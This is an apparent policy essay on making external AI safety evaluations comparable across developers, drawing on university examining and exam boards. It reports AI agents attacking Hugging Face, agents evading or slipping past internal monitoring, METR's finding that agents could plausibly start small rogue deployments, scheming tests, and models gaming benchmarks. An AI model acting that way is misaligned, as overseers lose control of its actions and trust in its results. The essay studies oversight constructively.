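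Keeping questions secret is harder with AI than with pupils. A school can collect the papers at the end, but an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's computers has to send every question there. The developer could promise not to store them, or let the evaluator run the model on computers that neither side can read alone. Holding back some questions for the final check before a major release also helps, since every use is another chance for a leak.

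### Keeping old models usable

Stored models work as anchors only if evaluators can still run them, and developers often withdraw old models to save computing power. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every model it had released publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights prevents the permanent loss of a reference model, but evaluators also need permission to use the model and compatible software. A shared standard could require each developer to let evaluators run two or three of its past models for several years.

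Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a good backup because no developer can withdraw them once people have copies. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier. Open-weight models could therefore anchor most of the scale for hacking ability, but evaluators would need the developers' own models for the part where the newest closed models fall.

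Old models may also turn out to be more capable than anyone thought. Suppose a stored model scored 40 in 2025, when the limit was 50. In 2026 the evaluator has better tools and gets 55 from the same model on the same test. A new model, tested with the better tools, scores 60.

The new model seems 20 points more capable when compared with the published score of 40. The difference is only five points when both models are tested with the same tools, and the other 15 come from better elicitation. Anyone measuring progress should use the five-point figure. But the stored model is over the limit when tested with the better tools, so its earlier pass was a mistake. If people are still using it, the developer should review its safeguards, because attackers can improve their tools too.

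Changes in tools also affect the conversion from one test to the next. If the evaluator runs the stored models on the new test with better tools and compares the results with old scores from worse tools, the new test will look easier than it is. The converted limit will then be too high and let too many models through. The evaluator therefore has to rerun the stored models on both versions with the same tools.

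### Changing the standard on purpose

A standard can change over time and still be comparable. It may need to change because a level of safety that was good enough for a weak model may be far too low for a strong one.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get a model's help with a weapon, and its safeguards stop 99% of them. Ten attempts succeed. If each success has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about one in 1,000. If the model is then replaced by a stronger one whose help is ten times as likely to lead to a catastrophe, the yearly risk with the same safeguards rises to about one in 100. The safeguards would have to stop 99.9% of attempts to keep the risk at about one in 1,000.

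A developer that left its requirement at 99% could truthfully say that it hadn't changed its standard for safeguards, even though its models had become ten times as dangerous. A published rule should therefore state both the requirement and the level of risk it is meant to achieve. Readers could then tell the following cases apart.

| What happened | Change to the rule | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|
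| The evaluator wrote a harder test | The limit falls from 50 to 35 | Same |
| Models became more dangerous | Safeguards must stop 99.9% of attempts instead of 99% | Same |
| The developer decided to be more cautious | The yearly risk must stay below one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000 | Lower |
| The developer relaxed its rule | The limit on the harder test is 40 instead of 35 | Higher |

The change in the last row is the easiest to hide, because lowering the limit from 50 to 40 looks like a stricter rule. But a 40 on the new test equals a 55 on the old one, so the developer has raised the limit by five points on the old scale. It may have good reasons, such as evidence that the old limit stopped harmless models. But it should publish the converted figure and those reasons before it uses the new limit, and run both tests on at least one release so that outsiders can check the conversion.

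Universities face the same choice when their students improve. If the standard for a first stays fixed, better students should earn more firsts, and the regulator would be wrong to treat every increase as inflation. To keep awarding firsts to the same share of students, universities would have to raise the standard. Either policy could be reasonable, but an employer comparing a 2011 graduate with a 2024 graduate needs to know which policy the universities followed.

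## What happens when an evaluator's findings are unwelcome

A developer that has quietly relaxed its limit won't want an evaluator to report it. The evaluator first writes a draft, and the developer comments on it. Someone then decides what the public may see, and someone, possibly the developer itself, decides whether anything has to change. During this process, a finding can become more accurate or be dropped. If bad findings are dropped more often at Birch than at Alder, Birch's clean record means less, even if both companies have equally strict evaluators.

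### A critical report inside a university

An external examiner who thinks a department marks too generously reports this to the university that appointed and pays the examiner. The examiner can rarely fix the problem. Suppose a module has 80 essays and the examiner reads 16, finding that four were marked about six marks too high and the other 12 look fine. If the sample is typical, about 20 of the 80 essays have inflated marks. Taking six marks off every essay would correct those 20 but penalise the other 60. The examiner will sensibly leave the marks alone and put the concern in the report, where it might help next year's students.

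Re-marking all 80 essays would be fairer, but a department may not have time before results are due. AI evaluators can use software to rescore every attempt in a test within hours. An evaluator who finds scoring errors in a sample should therefore be able to require a full rescore.

University managers have sometimes intervened in academics' judgements about standards, which goes further than ignoring a concern. Brown writes that evidence of such interventions, in a small number of cases, was one of the main causes of the 2009 parliamentary inquiry, and attributes them to competition for students, fees and places in league tables. There could have been more cases, since an examiner who gives in to pressure has little reason to tell anyone.

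When Brown was writing, the Quality Assurance Agency could put outside pressure on a university by periodically reviewing it and publishing a judgement of "confidence", "limited confidence" or "no confidence". A bad judgement could damage the university's reputation or reduce its funding. This was a serious threat, but it was poorly suited to an examiner's worry about a single module because the judgement covered the whole university.

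English universities now answer to the Office for Students, which has legal powers but has used them slowly and gently on degree algorithms. Three more year groups graduated before it reported on its three investigations, and it took no action over the two past breaches because both universities had already changed their rules.

Treating institutions leniently when they correct themselves gives them a good reason to do it early. But a model that passed under a faulty rule may still be in use after an AI developer fixes the rule, so leniency should depend on the developer listing all such models and re-evaluating any that people can still use.

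### Comments on the draft

Developers should see a draft of the evaluator's report, since evaluators make mistakes and developers know their own systems. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to GovAI, the two organisations planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits to clear up questions and address limitations in earlier versions of the report.

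A developer can also use the comment period to press the evaluator to soften a finding, and outsiders normally see only the final version. METR handled this well in May, when it reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's February risk report. It published one review of the report as first received and another that took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and it recommends reading the first.

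That review found serious problems with Anthropic's survey of staff about how they used its model. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no, which can matter in a small survey. For example, if one person in ten says yes, eight say no and one leaves the question blank, the true share of yeses could be 10% or 20%, but counting the blank as a no gives 10%.

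METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted that the risk was very low because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR also had material from an earlier review, for which Anthropic had given it five passages missing from a published report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

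Publishing both the first draft and the version revised after the developer's comments takes almost no extra work, and it lets readers see whether those comments corrected an error or only softened the language. An evaluator that can't publish its first draft could publish a list of the findings it changed after hearing from the developer, with the reason for each change.

### What readers lose to redactions and delays

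GovAI describes four levels of publication: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report with evidence. It also discusses exit clauses, under which a developer can block publication of the findings but must let the evaluator disclose the purpose and dates of the review. An exit clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it lets the company withhold the findings that matter most.

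Suppose evaluators carry out 100 reviews and 20 produce adverse findings. Developers block ten of the adverse reports, along with ten favourable ones that contain real secrets.

| | Reviews | Adverse | Share adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Published | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Blocked | 20 | 10 | 50% |

Anyone who reads only the published reports will think developers are safer than they are. A blocked review is also a warning sign, because in this example it is four times as likely to be adverse as a published one. So a customer or minister should never treat the fact that an independent review took place as proof that the developer passed. GovAI wants guarantees that developers can't block an evaluator's findings.

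Redactions can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. METR's spring report on several companies left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a narrower rule, which GovAI largely adopts. Under it, a company could redact material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.

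This rule is an improvement, but the same fact can be both unfavourable and commercially sensitive. For example, evidence that AI has greatly sped up a company's research could both alarm the public and help a competitor. It would help if evaluators could also say whether the redacted material made them more or less worried, though even this may sometimes reveal too much. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

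Any delay adds to the time an evaluation already takes. METR's other November publication, a review of Anthropic's August risk report, covered the models the company had on 15 July and came out 16 weeks later, on 5 November. That isn't slow for careful work, but the finding that those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold came too late to affect how Anthropic used them in the summer. If a developer can add its own delay, the evaluator should be able to tell the company's board about the finding in the meantime.

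### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings private. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. For example, in March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and found that changing one setting could make an agent's activity bypass the monitoring. Publishing that before Anthropic had fixed it would have shown anyone inside the company, and possibly the agents themselves, how to avoid being monitored.

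Evaluators who work on site also learn things by accident. GovAI points out that they may overhear conversations or pick up practical know-how that engineers never write down. Courts can force companies to hand over outside reports. A federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to produce a consultant's report on a data breach.

GovAI raises another problem that directly affects comparability. While embedded evaluation is voluntary, a company that lets evaluators in can be embarrassed or sued over what they find, while one that refuses faces neither risk. This is a fair complaint and a good reason to ask the same of every developer. It is a weaker reason to let the more open companies hide bad results, because the public would then learn little more from their reports than from the silence of the companies that refused.

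Many measures that protect secrets don't require anyone to weaken a finding. Evaluators can use the company's laptops, leave their notes in the building and agree not to join a competitor for a year. Some senior American bank examiners face a one-year ban on taking paid work from banks they have supervised. Someone planning to steal trade secrets would probably find it easier to get hired as an engineer than as an evaluator, and an engineer may be free to move straight to a competitor.

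### From the safety officer to the government

Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix one of the faults METR found in March, a bug that had left some agents' calls to helper agents unmonitored. But METR's public report doesn't describe any formal procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had declined to fix it. GovAI compares four possible arrangements.

| Who hears about the problem | Advantage | Weakness |
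|---|---|---|
| Staff, with no formal procedure | Little extra work | No assurance that anyone senior will act |
| A named senior employee responsible for safety | One person has to answer for the response | That person may play down bad news or lack authority |
| The board or another oversight body | It may be able to overrule managers | It may not be independent or powerful enough |
| A government body | It may have legal powers to investigate and require changes | Developers may refuse to take part |

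GovAI recommends the second and third steps now. It recommends adding the fourth as the practice matures, for grave problems that the other steps haven't resolved. The University of Westminster's rules set out a similar path for external examiners, from the vice-chancellor to the regulator. The English regulator can act on what it hears without the university's consent. An AI evaluator who has exhausted the developer's internal routes may have no comparable body to report to.

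GovAI deliberately leaves open which problems are serious enough to move up a step. Developers and evaluators will probably argue about this most, so they should settle it before work begins. Deadlines are easier to apply than words like "serious". Suppose an evaluator finds that Alder's monitoring misses a fifth of what its agents do. The agreement could give Alder's safety officer three working days to reply, then send the problem to the board if it remains after two weeks and to a government body if it remains after six weeks. If the danger is immediate, the evaluator could go straight to the top step.

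The evaluator also has to be there to see whether the developer meets the deadline. GovAI notes that an evaluator who has left may not learn whether the developer fixed a fault until the next review. If Transluce had found a fault in the last week of its six-week assessment at OpenAI, its team would have left well before a deadline like Alder's. Short assessments should therefore give the evaluator a right to come back and check.

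Transluce can already send its full report to a board committee. The AI Evaluator Forum wants every embedded evaluator to have prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board, which would also help when the safety officer is the one playing down the problem.

Apollo's right to say publicly when OpenAI won't confirm something is a milder form of pressure. Repeated refusals would look bad, but the public would not learn what OpenAI had refused to confirm, and nobody would have to fix anything. Evaluators should therefore have a route to the board as well as the right to publicize refusals.

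GovAI also wants developers to respond publicly to each report, saying which recommendations they will adopt and by when, explaining why they reject any others, and reporting their progress. This modest requirement would make developers much easier to compare. If Alder and Birch each receive ten recommendations, and Alder carries out nine but Birch only two, their evaluators' reports may look equally bad even though the companies are no longer equally safe.

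### What legislation and pledges add

An evaluator working under contract can publish, complain or leave, but can't order a company to do anything. Governments can give such orders, and several have begun to include outside evaluation in laws or formal pledges. Most of the provisions below concern whether an evaluation or audit takes place, not what a developer must do after a bad result.

- **The White House Accord on Super Intelligence.** Companies that signed it, including Anthropic, pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise and still ignore what the evaluators told it.
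- **The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.** Signatories must ensure that suitably qualified independent evaluators carry out model evaluations.
- **California's SB 53.** Developers of the most capable models must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of those models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
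- **Illinois's SB 315.** Large developers must explain in a published framework how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. They must also hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with the law's requirements.

California's rule may be the most useful when a finding is unwelcome, because it covers internal models, which some evaluators can't write about publicly. But the developer sends a summary, which can reduce a serious disagreement to a single line. The state would learn more if developers had to attach any outside evaluator's own conclusions. The Illinois audit checks only compliance with the law, so a developer could meet every requirement and still release a model that a competent evaluator thinks is dangerous.

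### Staff who talk to evaluators

Evaluators often depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that, according to the company, an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of the alleged violations.

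The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that Balesni, who worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

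Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders can't tell which happened here without knowing what information was involved. OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss former employees in public, but without an explanation, current staff have to guess what they are allowed to share.

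The three researchers fear that what OpenAI has said about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, has discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, evaluators could lose a lot of information even if the dismissals were justified. Suppose ten employees know about a problem and each independently has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If caution lowers each person's chance to 5%, the overall chance drops to about 40%. If only two people know, the same change lowers the overall chance from 36% to about 10%.

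A company could protect its secrets by writing down what employees may tell an evaluator, while permitting any honest answer to a question within the agreed scope. The evaluator has usually signed a confidentiality agreement, so what employees tell it is much less likely to become public than what they tell a journalist. If a manager wants to discipline an employee over a conversation with an evaluator, a board committee could review the case first.

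GovAI recommends that contracts also protect evaluators from legal action for testing within the agreed scope, and preserve their right to report serious dangers to the authorities without being punished by the developer or their own employer. It acknowledges that this could expose developers to more liability, and that it is hard to define what evaluators could report. The AI Evaluator Forum adds that evaluators need reliable funding even after an unflattering report. Evaluators could lose more than a university's external examiners, who risk only a small fee and have jobs elsewhere. There are only a handful of developers, so an evaluator who upsets one could lose access to a large part of the field.

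### When evaluators and developers disagree

METR and Anthropic have disagreed publicly twice. In May they disagreed over the evidence for a conclusion that METR accepted, and in November over whether models might have crossed a threshold. A single pass-or-fail verdict would have hidden both disagreements. Evaluators should therefore answer separately whether the risk is acceptable, whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion, and whether the model has crossed the threshold.

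The November disagreement was narrower than it sounds. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was that AI had sped up its research by a factor of just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Two reasonable people could agree on almost everything and still disagree about whether the speedup was above a limit of two.

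Publishing the estimates makes it easier to see why evaluators disagree. If one evaluator puts Alder's speed-up at 1.9 and another at 2.1, and both could easily be wrong by 0.4, they need better measurements. If both say 2.1 but only one thinks the threshold has been crossed, they are reading the rule differently, and whoever wrote it should clarify it. That case would also be a good example for the next calibration exercise.

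The AI Evaluator Forum calls on evaluators to share their disagreements, including those with the company's own employees. One drawback is that a developer can quote the more favorable evaluator, or say that the experts disagree and carry on. It could do much the same if the disagreement stayed private, but a public disagreement makes the argument easier.

The best protection is to decide in advance what happens when evaluators disagree. Suppose each of two evaluators would miss a dangerous model 30% of the time and wrongly fail a safe one 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If a model needs a pass from both, 9% of dangerous models pass and 19% of safe ones fail. If one pass is enough, 51% of dangerous models pass and 1% of safe ones fail. A developer that can choose the rule after seeing the reports will usually prefer to need only one pass, so the agreement should name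 the rule before either evaluator starts.

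## Comparing the main designs for auditing several developers

Agreeing in advance whose verdict counts can settle a dispute at one company, but it doesn't tell anyone how Alder's pass compares with Birch's. That depends on how the whole scheme is arranged. Developers, evaluators and governments have tried or proposed six main designs, and the tasks covered so far suggest five questions to ask about each:

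1. Do all developers face the same standard?
2. Have the evaluators compared their judgements on the same evidence?
3. Does someone other than the developer choose and pay them?
4. Do they review the verdict rule as well as the test results?
5. Does an anchor keep the standard steady from year to year?

### Each developer picks its own evaluators

Each developer usually hires its own external auditor, and this arrangement is about to spread. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promise adds a hiring deadline to the accord signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

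The order of the dates is also odd, because the companies have until 31 January to put in place minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, a month after they hire the people who might audit those controls. Even then, each company will have its own minimum, so six favourable audits wouldn't be comparable.

OpenAI has invited outside teams to test early versions of its models since GPT-4. It says these teams "apply their own methods" to reach a claim about a particular ability. For GPT-5, they looked at hacking, deception, planning for laboratory work, and how long the model could work alone. Letting specialists choose their methods is a good way to find problems the company missed, but nobody can compare the results with another company's.

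Which developers get tested also depends on who volunteers. METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models. Nine cover an OpenAI model and five an Anthropic model, including two that cover both. Three cover Chinese models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. None covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI.

The terms can change from one METR review to the next. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Sixteen days later, METR published much deeper reviews of Anthropic's research,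 and Anthropic had no veto over them. A reader who saw only "reviewed by METR" on all three could not tell how much they differed in depth and in the developer's control over publication.

The design's main strength is depth. METR's November review of Anthropic is one of the few cases where outsiders examined the verdict itself, because they could see the company's private reasoning and had time to challenge it.

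### One evaluator reviews four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is the best attempt so far to ask several developers the same questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR wanted to know whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into three parts:

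- **Could they do it?** METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also asked the companies how they used agents.
- **Would they try?** METR collected incidents from public reports, from the companies' private disclosures and from its own tests. It rated each by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its instructions and how much it had tried to hide.
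- **Would anyone stop them?** METR studied the companies' monitoring and how far a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

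This conclusion covers the four companies together. It helps a government judge how worried to be, but it doesn't show whether the companies were equally safe or one was much worse than the rest. METR needed each company's approval to publish non-public information, which would have made an open ranking difficult even if METR had wanted one.

The evidence was also deeper for Anthropic, the only company that let a METR researcher, David Rein, work inside and attack its monitoring. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) lists what Rein found, including overly broad permissions, computing jobs that escaped monitoring, and monitors that were trivial to trick. The other three companies may have had the same faults or worse, so published grades could have penalised Anthropic for its openness.

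Incident counts have a similar problem. Suppose agents at Alder and Birch each misbehave 20 times in a month. Alder monitors everything its agents do and Birch monitors a tenth of what its agents do, so Alder would report 20 incidents and Birch about two. An evaluator who compares companies this way needs to know how much of its agents' activity each one monitored.

A single team at least applies one understanding of the standard to every developer, and it can see things that an evaluator at one company can't. For example, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined capability index had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. An evaluator with only Anthropic's data would not have seen this difference,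 which means either that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

But a shared evaluator tends to miss the same problems at every developer, and it becomes an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents this year, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. An evaluator that held the secrets of every leading developer would need security about as good as theirs.

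METR thinks a periodic review of a whole company is much more promising for judging misalignment than a review of one model at release, but the four-company comparison hasn't yet been repeated. In May, 80,000 Hours expected a second round within a few months. METR lists only one exercise since then, its assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

### Rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried something close to external examining. Each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results in August. They turned off some safeguards around the models so the tests could run.

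OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four of its own models. The Claude models did very well at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour on tests of scheming. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic tested OpenAI's models and found o3 the best behaved, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, including by giving instructions for making drugs.

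OpenAI said these were not "apples-to-apples comparisons". In one test, for example, it replayed to Claude the conversations that human testers had developed to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. Claude did better, as OpenAI expected. If Anthropic had developed the attacks by testing Claude, the order might well have been reversed.

The choice of score can also change which model ranks higher. In OpenAI's tests of hallucination, or making things up, Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more errors. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 of the other 30 wrong, while another refuses 10 and gets 27 of the other 90 wrong. The first makes fewer false statements (15 against 27), but a larger share of its answers are wrong (50% against 30%), so each developer could in good faith prefer the measure that favours its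 own model.

Rivals are expert examiners, and this exercise needed no new institution. OpenAI said the exercise gave it a chance to re-examine its own tests. But rivals may want to embarrass the company they are testing, or to be kind because that company will test them next year. Both temptations are stronger when two companies always test each other than among universities, which have many potential examiners.

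Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, hoped the exchange would become a "regular practice", iAfrica reports. Both companies planned to widen it and wanted other developers to join, but no second round seems to have followed. OpenAI thought the tests had been fairly easy to run but wanted more standardised test software. It suggested that independent evaluators and government institutes were well placed to supply it.

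### Government institutes test everyone

The UK's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation don't depend on developers for income. They can also handle classified information about weapons, which a small nonprofit usually can't. Developers already give them early access to models. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI listed both among the outside testers of o3 and said its testers received early versions as well as final release candidates.

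Britain's AI Security Institute has the better record of testing over time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts models released since 2023 on hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, from those suited to a technical non-expert to those that need an expert. A second chart covers skills an AI system would need to act independently, including simplified versions of copying itself to other computers and doing AI research. These series are a good start towards an anchor, but they show how the whole field has advanced, and the institute doesn't use them to pass or fail individual companies.

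Neither institute generally decides whether a model may be released, so a developer can judge their results by its own rule and go ahead with the release. Developers also mostly grant access voluntarily, so an institute that published harsh comparisons might find it harder to get access to the next model.

Governments also have their own interests. In September 2025 the American center compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with leading American ones, and found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The gap is so large that it probably reflects a real weakness. But the center's mission includes promoting American AI, so a Chinese company would have good reason to want a second opinion. The results would be more convincing if the British, American and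 Singaporean institutes all tested the same models, and they already have some experience working together.

### Licensed auditors and England's examination boards

Another idea is to let private auditors compete for developers' business. Under proposals for independent verification organisations, a public body licenses the auditors and sets the outcomes they have to secure, and each developer hires one. Some versions, including SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have given some protection in lawsuits to developers that passed. Brundage and colleagues also envision a profession of outside auditors, whose conclusions would carry one of the four AI Assurance Levels.

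Competition among auditors could bring in money and talent faster than a government could hire, but it risks letting developers shop for the easiest auditor. No market for licensed AI auditors is old enough to show how serious this risk is, but England's school examinations have run on a similar model for decades.

Several exam boards offer the main qualifications that pupils take at 16 and 18. Schools choose a board for each subject and pay it a fee for each entry. National league tables give schools a strong reason to choose the exam their pupils will do best in. In December 2011, the *Daily Telegraph* secretly filmed examiners at paid seminars for teachers. Some hinted at what would be in the exams, and one told a reporter posing as a teacher that her board's geography course had surprisingly little content.

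The House of Commons Education Committee looked into the system in 2012. It worried mainly that boards could compete by offering less demanding courses, and it recommended common national syllabuses. It didn't want to merge the boards, because creating a single board would be disruptive and having one would bring its own risks. Ministers proposed giving each core subject to one board that September, but dropped the plan the following February.

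The regulator, Ofqual, has been able to do more about generous grading. It uses pupils' earlier results to predict how many should reach each grade with each board. If the prediction for a board is 20% top grades and the board wants to award 25%, it has to justify the difference. A board therefore can't easily win customers by grading generously, and has to compete on things like service, the style of its papers and the content that the rules leave open.

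So rivals do lower standards when they can, though a regulator can prevent much of this. Licensing AI auditors would therefore not be enough. There are too few developers for a regulator to rely on statistics as Ofqual does, so it would have to re-run part of each audit, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. It could also assign the auditors itself, which would stop developers from shopping for lenient ones but remove most of the competition between auditors.

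### Grading developers from public evidence

An outsider can compare every developer without permission by using only public information. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, does this in its *AI Safety Index*. Its staff collect evidence on a list of indicators, and a panel of independent experts grades each company. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI got Ds, and the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek got Fs.

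This design does well on independence. It also covers companies that refuse every other kind of review, which may be its most important advantage. The institute publishes the evidence along with the grades, so readers can disagree with the panel.

The panel relies mostly on what companies choose to publish, even when the institute supplements it with a questionnaire. It can't rerun tests or read internal incident reports, so a developer that has excellent safeguards but publishes little could get a worse grade than one with mediocre safeguards and a long policy. The grades are best read as a measure of how much a company has committed to and disclosed.

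They also have no fixed reference point between editions. OpenAI's grade rose to C+ in the December 2025 edition, but the number of indicators had increased from 33 to 35 since July. The company may have improved, or the changes to the indicators may have slightly favoured it. The panel could check by regrading the July evidence against the December indicators.

### The six designs side by side

Each design gets credit in the table for what it has done in practice, except licensed auditors, which are judged on evidence from the examination boards.

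| Design | Shared standard | Calibrated judges | Independent choice and pay | Reaches the verdict rule | Anchored over time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators of the developer's choice | No | No | Choice no, pay varies | Sometimes | No | OpenAI's outside testers use their own methods, though METR has reviewed Anthropic's conclusions. |
| One evaluator for several developers | Mostly | One team, unchecked by others | Partly | No | Not yet | METR asked four companies the same questions once, but tested monitoring from inside at only one. |
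| Rivals | No | No | No | No | No | OpenAI and Anthropic each used tests built for their own models. |
| Government institutes | Within each institute | Partly | Mostly | Rarely | Partly | The AI Security Institute has results on models released since 2023, but leaves release decisions to developers. |
| Licensed competing auditors | If the regulator insists | If the regulator insists | No | Possible | Possible | England's boards competed on content, while Ofqual's predictions limited generous grading. |
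| Public scorecards | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only published rules | Weakly | The Future of Life Institute grades every company on one list, which changes between editions. |

No design does well on all five questions. Government institutes probably come closest, but they mostly lack authority over the decision that matters. Evaluators chosen by the developer do worst on comparability, but they have examined most closely how a company reached its verdict. It would therefore be a mistake to abolish them for the sake of a uniform standard.

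### The case for evaluators who disagree

A serious argument against making every developer use one standard is that a standard fixed now could lock in a bad test. Cotra points out that the field has no settled methods for reliably testing whether an advanced model would try to escape human control, and that good results on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the models to game them. Every developer would also have the time and the motive to learn how to pass a fixed test, whereas several evaluators with different methods are harder to prepare for.

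Using several different methods can also catch more faults than using one standard method. Suppose a standard review finds 60% of serious faults, while three evaluators using their own methods each find only 40%. If their successes are independent, together they find 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

But this works only if all three examine the same company. If Alder, Birch and a third developer each hire only one of them, each company gets a review that finds 40% of its faults, which is worse than the standard review. No company then benefits from the variety of methods in the field. Something similar is happening now with the embedded evaluators.

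Disagreement has the same limitation. Suppose the first evaluator passes Alder and the second fails Birch. Most people would conclude that Alder is safer. Now suppose both evaluators examine both files.

| | Alder's file | Birch's file |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | Pass | Pass |
| Second evaluator | Fail | Fail |

The second evaluator is stricter, and the original verdicts were not evidence about the companies. If both evaluators had passed Alder and failed Birch, the difference between the companies would most likely be real. Either result is worth knowing and takes only one extra reading of each file.

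A sensible design would standardise the parts that people need for comparison and leave evaluators free with the rest. Evaluators could give every developer the same core tests, keep the same records and report their verdicts in the same form. People who think differently could then run an open-ended search for other problems. When that search finds a new problem, evaluators should add a test for it to the core tests.

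### Are there enough people?

AI evaluators have far fewer staff than the 10,000 to 15,000 external examiners Peddie estimates. METR has about 35 employees, and the AI Security Institute, the largest of the main evaluators, had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes evaluators who feel "woefully under-resourced" and are struggling to build benchmarks fast enough and run all the assessments that companies and governments ask for.

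External examiners spend only a few days a year on the job, so the gap is smaller than it looks. If 12,500 examiners each work five days, that is 62,500 days, or about 280 full-time jobs. The examiners also cover every subject at well over a hundred universities.

METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much staff time such audits need. According to Bot Mutiny, it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over 11 weeks and included about 15 staff interviews. That is about 27.5 person-weeks. Assessing six developers every quarter would mean 24 assessments a year, or about 660 person-weeks, which is 15 people if each works 44 weeks a year.

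A team of fifteen is easy to assemble, but it would cover only one topic. If monitoring, security controls and alignment each took as much work, the total would be 60 people, nearly twice METR's whole staff. Testing each major release anew would require more. Even so, a few rich companies and governments can afford one or two hundred specialists. Finding them is harder, because the developers want to hire the same people and can pay them far more.

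The shortage is another argument for a shared core. If six auditors each write their own hacking test, they duplicate much of the work. Instead, one team could build the test while the others look for what it misses.

### A workable combination

The best scheme available now would probably combine several designs. A government institute, or a nonprofit paid from a common pool, would run the core tests on every developer's most capable model, including models in internal use. Developers would keep their embedded evaluators, who know the company and can follow up on unexpected findings. Twice a year, each evaluator would judge a few of the others' evidence files without knowing whose they were. Public scorecards would cover any developer that stayed out, and staying out should count against it.

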